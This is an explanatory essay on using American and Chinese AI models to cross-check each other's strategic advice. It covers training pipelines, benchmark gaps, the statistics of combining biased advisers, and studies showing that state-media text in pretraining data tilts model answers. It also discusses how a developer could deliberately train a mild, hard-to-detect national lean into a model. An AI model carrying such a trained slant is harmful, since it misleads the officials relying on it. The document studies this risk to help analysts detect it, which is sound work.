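# Using American and Chinese AI models to cross-check strategic advice

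## What the cross-check is, and how the models are made

AI language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question. Governments and analysts have begun to ask them for strategic advice, meaning judgements or recommendations on foreign policy, defence and crises. Most of the strongest models come from companies in two rival countries, the United States and China. An analyst can therefore cross-check an answer from one country's model by putting the same question to a model from the other, in order to find errors in the first answer. Leaders have long done this with human advisers, and in both cases the hope is that the second adviser does not share the first one's mistakes.

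A small public example is GZERO Media's *How three different AIs would solve the Ukraine war*. Journalists put the same questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The Trump administration had just brokered a ceasefire in Gaza, and the journalists wanted to know what it meant for Ukraine. When they asked for the odds of peace in Ukraine within a year, DeepSeek's answer was 15%, ChatGPT's 10 to 15% and Mistral's 30 to 40%.

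The match between the American and Chinese numbers is not yet a good reason to trust them. Both models may have learned from the same analysts' commentary, in which case the second number is not independent of the first. The journalists also showed each model all three answers after every round, so each had seen the others' views on Gaza by the time they asked for odds. And each figure comes from a single attempt, though the same model can return a different figure on the next.

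The disagreements are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's first answer treated American success in Gaza as hypothetical, while the other two models' answers treated it as fact. This could reflect Chinese scepticism about American diplomacy, or it could equally be that DeepSeek's information stopped before the ceasefire. DeepSeek's advice to Trump was to lock in higher European defence spending and reshape the alliance to America's advantage. A suspicious reader could find a Chinese interest in that, although ChatGPT's advice also had Europe carrying more of the cost.

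A model from a rival country may give an independent view, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It may instead repeat the first model's view, including shared errors, which are mistakes both models make because of something they have in common. Or it may have a different bias, such as a national slant, which is a systematic lean for or against a particular state. Agreement between the two models is good evidence if they are independent, but almost worthless if they are near-copies. If both are biased, the value of their agreement depends on which way each one leans. The first step in judging which case applies is to look at how the models are made.

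### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. It writes an answer by making such predictions one after another.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The company gathers a huge collection of text and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that text well. The model learns facts, arguments and ways of framing a conflict from this text without anyone choosing them individually. The company influences this stage directly by choosing sources and languages, while a state's influence is mostly indirect, through what its press prints and what its censors remove from the web. Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example that English-language news from the United States may dwell on elections and Arabic-language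 news from Kuwait on oil politics, so models that learn from one or the other end up better informed on different subjects. Ülgen also cites a 2023 study by the social scientist Gert-Jan Hofstede, who used 24 questions in five languages to place ChatGPT on six cultural dimensions and found it closest to American culture.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much an American model's training data overlaps with a Chinese model's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code or dataset sizes, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. Only four of 95 notable models released in 2025 were fully open source.

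Post-training then turns the text predictor into something that behaves like an adviser. People or other models write examples of good answers and grade the model's attempts, and the company adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. The model's tone, caution and expressed values come largely from this stage, as do most of its refusals to answer. The law can influence the model much more directly at this stage, because a government can order a company to keep a subject out of the model's answers and then test whether it has complied.

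Developers can post-train the same pretrained model more than once. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the newer model is a post-trained version of the older one, so an analyst who consulted both would get much less than two independent opinions. The same problem can arise between American and Chinese models. Some American products run on Chinese models, and US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think distillation was the only reason for Chinese progress.

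On a company's own website or app, additional software operates between the model and the user. A filter can block a question or cut off an answer partway through, hidden instructions can set the model's role, and a search tool can supply current web pages. Regulators have the most control here because they can hold the service's operator responsible for what users see. But this software isn't part of the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere avoids the company's filter but keeps all the effects of pretraining and post-training. Testing DeepSeek's app is therefore different from testing its downloaded model, which is why it matters that GZERO Media did not name the versions its journalists used.

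The last influence is the language of the prompt, which the user chooses. Ülgen asked Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement were valid. Qwen's English answer was that they were not entirely valid in principle, and it cited the right of sovereign nations to choose their alliances. Its Chinese answer described the concerns as reasonable and referred to a squeeze on Russia's security space. The model's parameters were presumably the same both times. The models Ülgen tested are now about two years old, and a single pair of answers can differ by chance, but an analyst who asks a Chinese model questions only in English may be getting its more Western answers.

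### Open weights

Most of the leading American models run only on computers that their makers control. Many of the strong Chinese ones have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. This slightly overstates what open models provide, because a download normally includes the parameters but not the training text. Users can examine how the model behaves but not the text it was trained on. Edelman also warned that many models marketed as open are only partly open.

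Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings discussion, said that Chinese companies publish their weights mainly to win users abroad. Low prices also help. Edelman said American firms had told him privately that they were uneasy about Chinese open models but would use them anyway, at about 5% of the cost of American ones. The split between open Chinese models and closed American ones has exceptions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's service and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as having open weights.

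Running a downloaded model also takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes. A ministry can buy the hardware for that, but a lone analyst will probably rent it, so the question will still pass through somebody else's computers.

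### The current models and the gap between them

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, competing at the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive models. Anyone seeking "the Chinese view" therefore has to choose among many models, and the choice may affect the answer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The Chinese models' scores below are from October 2026. The American models' scores are from November and come from the company's profile *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

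| Model | Company | Country | Open weights | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | No | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | US | No | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | US | No | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Yes, since 4 November | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Yes | 32 |

The best Chinese model in the table is therefore 19 points behind the best American one. On 4 December EconoTimes still reported a gap of 11 to 12 points, which fits the American models that led in October but leaves out Fable 5.2.

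Other measures differ, some widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. For the best open-weight models of any country, it put the lag behind closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index in April, reported that the gap had largely closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and partly because they rely on different tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model went from three points to 12. The new version relies mostly on questions that developers cannot see in advance, which is a reason to trust it more. Even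 in the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one test of command-line work, but scored 37% against the leader's 68% on a set of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions.

The gap may widen again. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

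The gap matters for a cross-check because a weaker second model will sometimes disagree simply by being wrong. These scores cannot show how often that happens on strategic questions, since none of the nine evaluations tests judgement in foreign policy. A high score does not guarantee competent office work either. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its own office, and that none met its standard for employees.

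### Who is asking

An American agency that consults a Chinese model has the easier technical job, because it can run Kimi or DeepSeek on its own machines without sending the question to China. But the second opinion comes from a weaker model, which may favor the government that the advice is about.

For a Chinese ministry, the American second opinion comes from the stronger model, but the best American models run on servers that American companies control. The ministry would have to send its question to them, and a question about something like a blockade can reveal more than the answer is worth. The ministry could instead run an American open-weight model on its own servers, but these models are weaker. In August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within days of each other, the open model scored about 140 on Epoch AI's capability index and the closed one 150. Amazon's Ergo,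 released with downloadable weights on 1 December 2026, has narrowed that gap. EconoTimes reported that it had reached the benchmark level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after 177 days.

Users in a third country can consult both American and Chinese models, and both are foreign to them. Edelman described European officials at the Munich Security Conference who feared that Washington might cut off the American services they depend on, and who also worried about hidden security risks in Chinese ones. These users have less reason to favor either model as the domestic one, so they can learn about both from a disagreement between them. Comparing the two will not reveal a blind spot they share, for instance about the interests of smaller states, but adding a local model might. In GZERO Media's exchange, the European model, Mistral, stood apart for its optimistic answers, but one interview is not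 enough to tell whether they reflected a European view or were just a mistake.

### Why there is rarely an answer key

A user can check which of two answers to a sum or a coding problem is right, but can seldom do this with strategic questions. The outcome may be years away, and even then it is only weak evidence of which answer was better. For example, DeepSeek put the probability of peace within a year at 15%, while the middle of Mistral's range was 35%. If the year ends without peace, DeepSeek will have given that outcome a probability of 85% and Mistral 65%, so the result favours DeepSeek by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1. It would take nine unrelated questions with the same two forecasts, all ending the same way, to push the ratio past 10 to 1.

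Recommendations are harder to check than forecasts. Suppose that Trump had followed DeepSeek's advice on European defence spending and the war had then ended. No one could rerun the year without the advice to see whether it made the difference. Acting on good advice can also remove the evidence that it was right, as when a government heeds a warning and prevents the attack. Researchers therefore count shared errors mostly on exam-style questions with known answers. Applying their figures to strategic advice assumes that models share errors on war and diplomacy about as often as they do on exam subjects such as chemistry.

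## When a second, differently biased adviser adds information

An analyst who doesn't know the right answer can still work out how much a second adviser should help, given some assumptions about the errors each adviser makes. The simplest case is a numerical estimate. Suppose a ministry asks an American and a Chinese model how many weeks an island could hold out under a blockade, then averages their answers.

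### Averaging two estimates

Each answer is the truth plus a bias, a shared error and a private error. A model's bias, b1 for the first model and b2 for the second, is the amount by which it misses on average, for instance because it consistently overrates the defender. A shared error affects both models and might come from a mistaken report about the island's fuel that both learned from. A private error affects only one model, as when it gets a sum wrong. Shared and private errors vary from question to question and average to zero over many questions. Their variances, S and P, are the averages of their squares.

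The first model alone has an expected squared error of b1² + S + P. For the average of the two answers it is:

((b1 + b2)/2)² + S + P/2

The average contains half of each bias, so opposed biases can cancel. It contains all of the shared error, which is the same in both answers, and half of each private error. Halving an error divides its square by four, so the two private errors together contribute P/4 + P/4 = P/2. This is the two-adviser case of a general result that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, restates that result.

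Suppose the first model overestimates by three weeks on average, S is 4 and P is 12. The table compares possible second advisers. The typical miss is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Second adviser | Bias term | Shared error | Private error | Total | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 5.0 weeks |
| Opposite bias | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.2 weeks |
| Same bias | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | 4.4 weeks |
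| Opposite bias, all other errors shared | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.0 weeks |
| Near-copy of the first | 9 | 16 | 0 | 25 | 5.0 weeks |

Opposite biases cancel completely only if they are the same size. If the first model overestimates by one week and the second underestimates by seven, their average is three weeks too low, which is a larger bias than the first model has alone.

A weak second adviser can also do harm. Suppose neither model is biased, but the private variance is 12 for the stronger model and 48 for the weaker one. The stronger model alone has an expected squared error of 16, while a simple average of the two has 19. The ministry could reduce the error to 13.6 by giving the stronger model 80% of the weight, but it would have to know roughly how much weaker the other model was.

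Opposed biases help because they make the two estimates more likely to fall on either side of the truth, which Larrick and Soll call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006). If the true figure is 20 weeks and the advisers estimate 14 and 24, they miss by five weeks on average, but the average of their estimates misses by only one. Estimates of 24 and 28 don't bracket the truth, so their average misses by six weeks, the same as the advisers' average error. Larrick and Soll also found that people often wrongly expect an average to be no more accurate than the typical estimate that went into it.

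In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) measured the gain from combining human advisers' opinions. Students estimated the calories in various foods. Single estimates were off by an average of 91.2 calories, compared with 74.1 when two estimates were averaged and 55.2 when six were. Adding a second opinion therefore cut the average error by about 19%. If the students' errors had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been roughly 29%, so they probably shared some errors.

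The same experiment shows a risk for analysts who have already made up their minds. Students who gave their own estimate first and then saw five others missed by 76.2 calories, slightly worse than averaging two opinions. They kept their first estimate unchanged about half the time. Other students saw six estimates without knowing which food they were for and missed by only 66.0 calories.

Shared errors also limit what an analyst can gain by asking more models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, if S and P are equal and there are no biases, two advisers are as informative as 1.33 independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. An analyst who polled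 a dozen Chinese models could easily have less evidence than a dozen independent advisers would provide.

In principle, errors can also be negatively related, so that one adviser tends to guess too high on the questions where the other guesses too low. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that the covariance, S in the formula, can be positive or negative. A negative value would make two advisers better together than two independent ones, but models that learn from much of the same text seem unlikely to have negatively related errors.

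### Yes-or-no questions

The formula applies to averages, and answers to yes-or-no questions can't be averaged. For these questions, the user needs to know how often two advisers are wrong when they agree.

Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and they are right in 94% of those. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means they always err together, both are wrong in 12% of cases (0.04 + 0.16 × 0.5) and both are right in 72%. When they agree, they are then right about 86% of the time.

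| Error correlation | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | First adviser's mistakes that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 94% | 82% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The last column matters most for a cross-check, since the user is looking for the first adviser's mistakes. It falls much faster than the column before it. At a correlation of 0.5, the second adviser still adds a little confidence but misses 60% of the first adviser's mistakes. We can only learn where real pairs of models fall in this table by measuring them.

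When two equally good advisers disagree, each is right half the time, so the user learns only that the question needs more work. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the stronger adviser is right 63% of the time.

Agreement between two independent advisers is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because advisers who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. Suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if there are two options and 98% of the time if there are four. This extra benefit disappears if a common source leads both to the same wrong option.

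People are bad at allowing for any of this. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, gave participants either independent opinions or dependent ones that tended to agree. Participants made more accurate judgements with the independent opinions but were more confident with the dependent ones. An official who gets the same advice from an American and a Chinese model could easily become overconfident in the same way, because the political distance between the two countries makes the models look independent.

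### When the lean is known

If a ministry knows that a model overestimates by three weeks, it can subtract three weeks, so a known bias in a numerical estimate does little damage. When the model answers yes or no, the ministry can't subtract the bias, but it can still correct for it by giving a yes a different weight from a no.

The claim that American export controls are failing to slow China's chipmakers suits the Chinese state. Suppose a state-aligned Chinese model affirms such claims 95% of the time when they are true and 70% of the time when they are false. An affirmation is then only 1.36 times as likely if the claim is true, so a user who thought the claim 50% likely should move up to 58%. The model denies such claims 5% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. A denial is therefore six times as likely if the claim is false, and the same user should move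 down to 14%.

The denial is a statement against interest, meaning one that goes against the adviser's known bias. Human advisers provide the same kind of evidence. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) mentions that George W. Bush's administration included both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it. An argument for the war would have been stronger evidence coming from Powell than from Rumsfeld.

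This doesn't make the biased model a better adviser overall. If half of such claims are true, its answers are right 62.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the neutral advisers in the earlier example. It also denies a claim in only 17.5% of cases, so the user will learn very little from most consultations.

A biased adviser can be the only one that can change a decision. Suppose an official thinks the odds are 5 to 1 that the controls are failing, and will abolish them if that is more likely than not. A neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 4. If that adviser says the controls are working, the odds are still 5 to 4 that they are failing, and the official abolishes them. The same answer from the state-aligned Chinese model shifts the odds by a factor of 6, to 5 to 6, and the official keeps the controls. Consulting the Chinese model improves fewer than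 one decision in a hundred, but the neutral adviser's answer would never change the decision.

Myers (1998) made this argument about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, using a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert and three historical cases. Myers argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Calvert had concluded that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advice that favors what they already think.

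So the domestic model is sometimes the better one to ask for a cross-check. An official who wants to abolish the controls can learn a lot from a Chinese model's answer defending them. An official who wants to keep them may learn more from a hawkish American model, if its answer is that the controls have failed.

All of this depends on knowing the lean, and the factor of 6 is sensitive to small errors because it comes from dividing by a small number. If the model denies true claims 10% of the time instead of 5%, the factor falls to 3. Even testing the model on 100 true claims leaves the factor uncertain. If it denies five of them, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, which puts the factor between about 3 and 18.

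Misjudging the direction of a model's bias is worse. A developer might overcorrect a model on one sensitive topic, so that its answers there lean against its own state. Suppose it affirms the convenient claim with probability 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A denial is then the expected answer, and should shift the odds against the claim by a factor of only 1.36. A user who starts at 50% and still treats the denial as a statement against interest will lower their estimate to 14%, when the evidence only justifies lowering it to 42%.

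A model's lean can also vary by topic or prompt language, as Ülgen's two Qwen answers on NATO suggest. A lean averaged over many topics is then wrong for most of them. In numerical estimates, variation that the user can't predict behaves like a private error, so averaging the models' estimates reduces it, but subtracting the average lean doesn't.

### Experts who choose what to say

Economists have studied biased advisers for decades, but mostly advisers who know the truth and decide how much of it to reveal. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a single adviser wants a somewhat different decision from the one best for the leader, and can say anything without penalty. The adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer their preferences are, the more the leader can learn.

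This example restates one from *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024). A threat falls on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The leader wants the response to match the threat, and the adviser wants it 10 points higher. The leader cannot believe exact figures, because the adviser would then inflate them. But the adviser can credibly say whether the threat is above or below 30. The leader then responds at the middle of that range, which is 15 or 65. When the threat is exactly 30, the adviser wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. At any lower threat the adviser prefers 15, and at any higher one 65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the adviser wants a response 25 or more points higher than the leader does, the leader can learn nothing from the adviser.

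Krishna and Morgan showed in *A model of expertise* (2001) that consulting a second expert always helps when the two experts' biases are opposed and never helps when they point the same way. With opposed biases, an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth.

A second model with the same bias can still be worth consulting. In the blockade table, it reduced the typical miss from 5.0 weeks to 4.4. This seems to contradict the result for experts with the same bias, but Krishna and Morgan's experts know the truth, so they have no individual errors to average out. Language models make many mistakes unrelated to national interest, and averaging two models' answers can reduce those mistakes, although the average will keep the shared bias.

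*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) considers advisers who can hide facts but not invent them, because the decision maker can verify what they say. A sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competing advisers, because an adviser's silence on an important point is suspicious. An unsophisticated decision maker can't generally rely on competition, but if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, they need less knowledge and sophistication. These results apply to an AI model's answer only insofar as the user can check its facts, because a model can invent a source.

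### Models whose lean comes from training

A language model's lean is already in its parameters when the user asks a question. In Wolitzky's terms, this makes the model more like an adviser committed to a fixed reporting rule, with set probabilities for each answer in each situation, than one who chooses each message freely. The blockade formula and the state-aligned example assume only such probabilities, so both apply to models even if nobody intended the lean.

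Migrow and colleagues found that adding a second adviser can make the first one less truthful, a problem that largely goes away when the advisers are AI models. Suppose a human adviser wants a decision 10 points higher than the truth justifies. If a lie would move the decision by 30 points, it would overshoot the adviser's goal by 20, while the truth would fall short by only 10, so the adviser tells the truth. Once the leader is also listening to someone else, the same lie may move the decision by only 15 points. It then overshoots by 5, so lying gets the adviser closer to the goal than telling the truth. An AI model that isn't told about the other model gives the same answers as before, so consulting a second one doesn't make the first more biased.

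The leader also loses some advantages. Wolitzky describes a leader who gets the truth by threatening that, if the two advisers' reports differ, the leader will take a decision both dislike. The threat works only on advisers who anticipate it, and Wolitzky doubts that the arrangement is robust even then. Reading silence as bad news fails for a similar reason. If training makes a model avoid a subject altogether, the model will stay silent whether the truth is good or bad for its state, so the leader can't infer which from its silence.

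The developer can still choose strategically what lean to train into the model. An example from Wolitzky's lecture shows what a state might want. Suppose a foreign official gives a claim even odds and will act on it only when at least 75% sure. The developer trains the model to affirm the claim whenever it is true, and also in a third of the cases where it is false. An affirmation then leaves the official 75% sure, so the official acts in two thirds of cases, compared with half if the model always gave the true answer. This works even if the official knows exactly how the model behaves. With the cruder lean, where the model affirms 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones, an affirmation would leave the same official only 58% sure and unwilling to act. A state hoping to influence careful users would therefore prefer a mild lean, which is also harder to detect.

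A developer can also change a model's lean later. If the model runs on the company's servers, an update may make users' earlier corrections for that lean wrong. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same until the user replaces it, so measurements of its lean stay valid for longer.

If a question has several parts, the user may be able to avoid some of the bias. Wolitzky presents a result by the economist Marco Battaglini for two experts whose biases concern different aspects of a decision. The leader can ask each expert only about the aspects where that expert is unbiased, and combine the answers. For example, if one model's bias affects its estimates of military strength and the other's affects its estimates of economic damage, the ministry can take the economic estimate from the first and the military estimate from the second. With strategic experts, this can fail when only some combinations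 of answers are possible, because an expert may slant one answer to make another possible. Trained models don't make that calculation, but the user still has to find subjects on which each model is unbiased, and the method doesn't work if both are biased on the same subjects.

Recommendations depend on goals as well as facts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several competing, strategic AI systems, each with somewhat wrong goals. The user can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned system if some weighted mixture of the systems' goals is close to the user's own. With only one American and one Chinese model, the user's goals would have to be close to a mixture of those two models' goals. A government that cares mainly about its own fishing grounds may not meet this condition, since neither model may give those grounds any weight. The condition becomes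 easier to meet as the user adds more varied models, which is another reason for such a government to consult a local one.

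## The text that both countries' models learn from

American and Chinese developers draw their pretraining data largely from the public web, so their data certainly overlaps. The amount of overlap depends on sources and filters that the companies mostly keep secret, but researchers have traced a few kinds of text well enough to show where the two countries' models are likely to repeat each other.

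### What is known about the collections

The best-known shared source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its software fetches about two billion pages for each monthly release, and by February 2024 the archive covered more than 250 billion. Other groups filter these pages, remove duplicates and publish the resulting datasets. One of these, FineWeb, has over 15 trillion tokens of English (a token is a word or part of one). *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that its companion, FineWeb-2, has over 3 trillion words in all other languages combined. A developer who doesn't adjust the mix of languages will therefore get mostly English.

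Developers used to publish more about their training data. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that Meta's first Llama models learned from a mixture that was 82% web pages from Common Crawl. Computer code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, and the rest was scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. Meta's report on Llama 2, later that year, no longer listed the sources but said the text was almost 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, described removing duplicates across 91 releases of Common Crawl. The company later reported that its V2 model had learned from about 12% more Chinese text than English. Meta and DeepSeek therefore drew on the same web archive, but DeepSeek used far more Chinese text.

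Those reports are more than two years old, and Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) noted that AI companies don't give researchers access to their data sources. Developers that use the same archive may still train on different text, because each filters it differently. Distillation can also add overlap that wouldn't appear in a list of sources.

### Chinese state text in the training data

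The most detailed evidence that American and Chinese models share a source concerns news that the Chinese state writes or selects. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace this text.

The researchers began with two collections of articles. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They set the threshold for a match high enough that human checkers judged at least 85% of pairs to involve copying, even among those just above it.

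About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia.

Only about 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. The sites with the most matches included a site for reading novels and the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages contained a passage or some standard official wording rather than a whole article. A developer who blocked the addresses of Chinese state outlets would therefore still keep most of this text.

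The commercial companies' collections, unlike CulturaX, are not public, so the second study tested whether American models had memorised the same material. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. Two Claude models and three GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. These rates don't show how much state text the companies used, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

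The state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess than the ordinary web phrases. To check whether official slogans are easy to guess, the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX. They found that 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with about 6% of the state phrases.

In the third study, researchers tested how such text affects a model. They made three versions of Llama 2 13B, which had learned from very little Chinese, by continuing its pretraining on different text. The first version was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers.

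After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two also moved in that direction, but less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English.

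The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because text that a model sees late in training tends to influence it more, and a commercial developer would mix state articles with the rest of the training text. The effect also shrank when the researchers did post-training in Chinese instead of English. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't claim to know how closely their experiments resemble commercial training.

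### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models absorbed this text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They then translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which answer came from which prompt. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

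With an AI model as the judge, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The more capable model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when the prompt was in Chinese. A fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern.

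The last study covered 37 countries, not including China. In each, at least 70% of the speakers of the national language live in the country. The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to favour its government in the national language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, the models' answers differed little between the two languages, or favoured the government slightly more in English.

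This last result is only a correlation, and the authors accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may write more favorably about China even without state scripts. The third study is evidence against that being the full explanation, because scripted news moved the model further than other Chinese news did. A developer could also have post-trained a model differently in each language. The authors argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together. This is reasonable, but they can't compare any commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without text from state-controlled media.

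The commercial models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since posted replications with newer models on their project website. They report that the memorisation, language and cross-country results held for the newest models available at publication.

### Consequences for a cross-check

An American model asked a question in Chinese may give the same answer as a Chinese model because both learned from the same state text. For example, a ministry might ask both models, in Chinese, whether China's leadership would stay united through a long blockade, and both might answer yes. State media rarely describe a divided leadership, so both answers may come from the same official wording.

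The choice of language could make a large difference to how much a user should trust the American model's answer. Suppose the model affirms 90% of true claims like this one in either language, but affirms 20% of false ones in English and 60% in Chinese. A yes in English is then 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while a yes in Chinese is only 1.5 times as likely. A user who starts at even odds should be 82% confident in the claim after a yes in English and 60% confident after a yes in Chinese. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how often they were wrong, and a more favourable answer can sometimes be more accurate.

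Models that learn from the same text can still answer differently. When the same researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both languages. GPT-4o also judged the answers, which is a weakness, but the result is too lopsided for the choice of judge to explain much of it. An American model questioned in Chinese therefore seems to move towards the Chinese position without reaching it. The user can see part of this movement by asking the American model the same question in both languages. If its answer changes, any agreement between its Chinese answer and the Chinese model's deserves less weight.

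### The English-language counterpart

Asking both models in English avoids much of the Chinese state text, but both may then rely on the same English sources. Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English, and much English writing about war and diplomacy repeats what American officials, news agencies and think tanks say. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, for example, many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days. A model trained on what they wrote at the time could easily have learned that forecast, whether its developer was American or Chinese.

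Nobody appears to have published a matching study of American government text. Such a study would search the English web for passages copied from Pentagon and State Department statements and test whether Kimi or DeepSeek can complete their distinctive phrases. It would then train a model further on that text and check whether its advice changed.

Li and colleagues counted pages from state and public media in FineWeb, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. American outlets such as Voice of America had the most English pages, with 15.7 million, followed by Russian outlets with 8.3 million. Chinese outlets ranked tenth with 2.4 million. All state and public media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, and about 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2.

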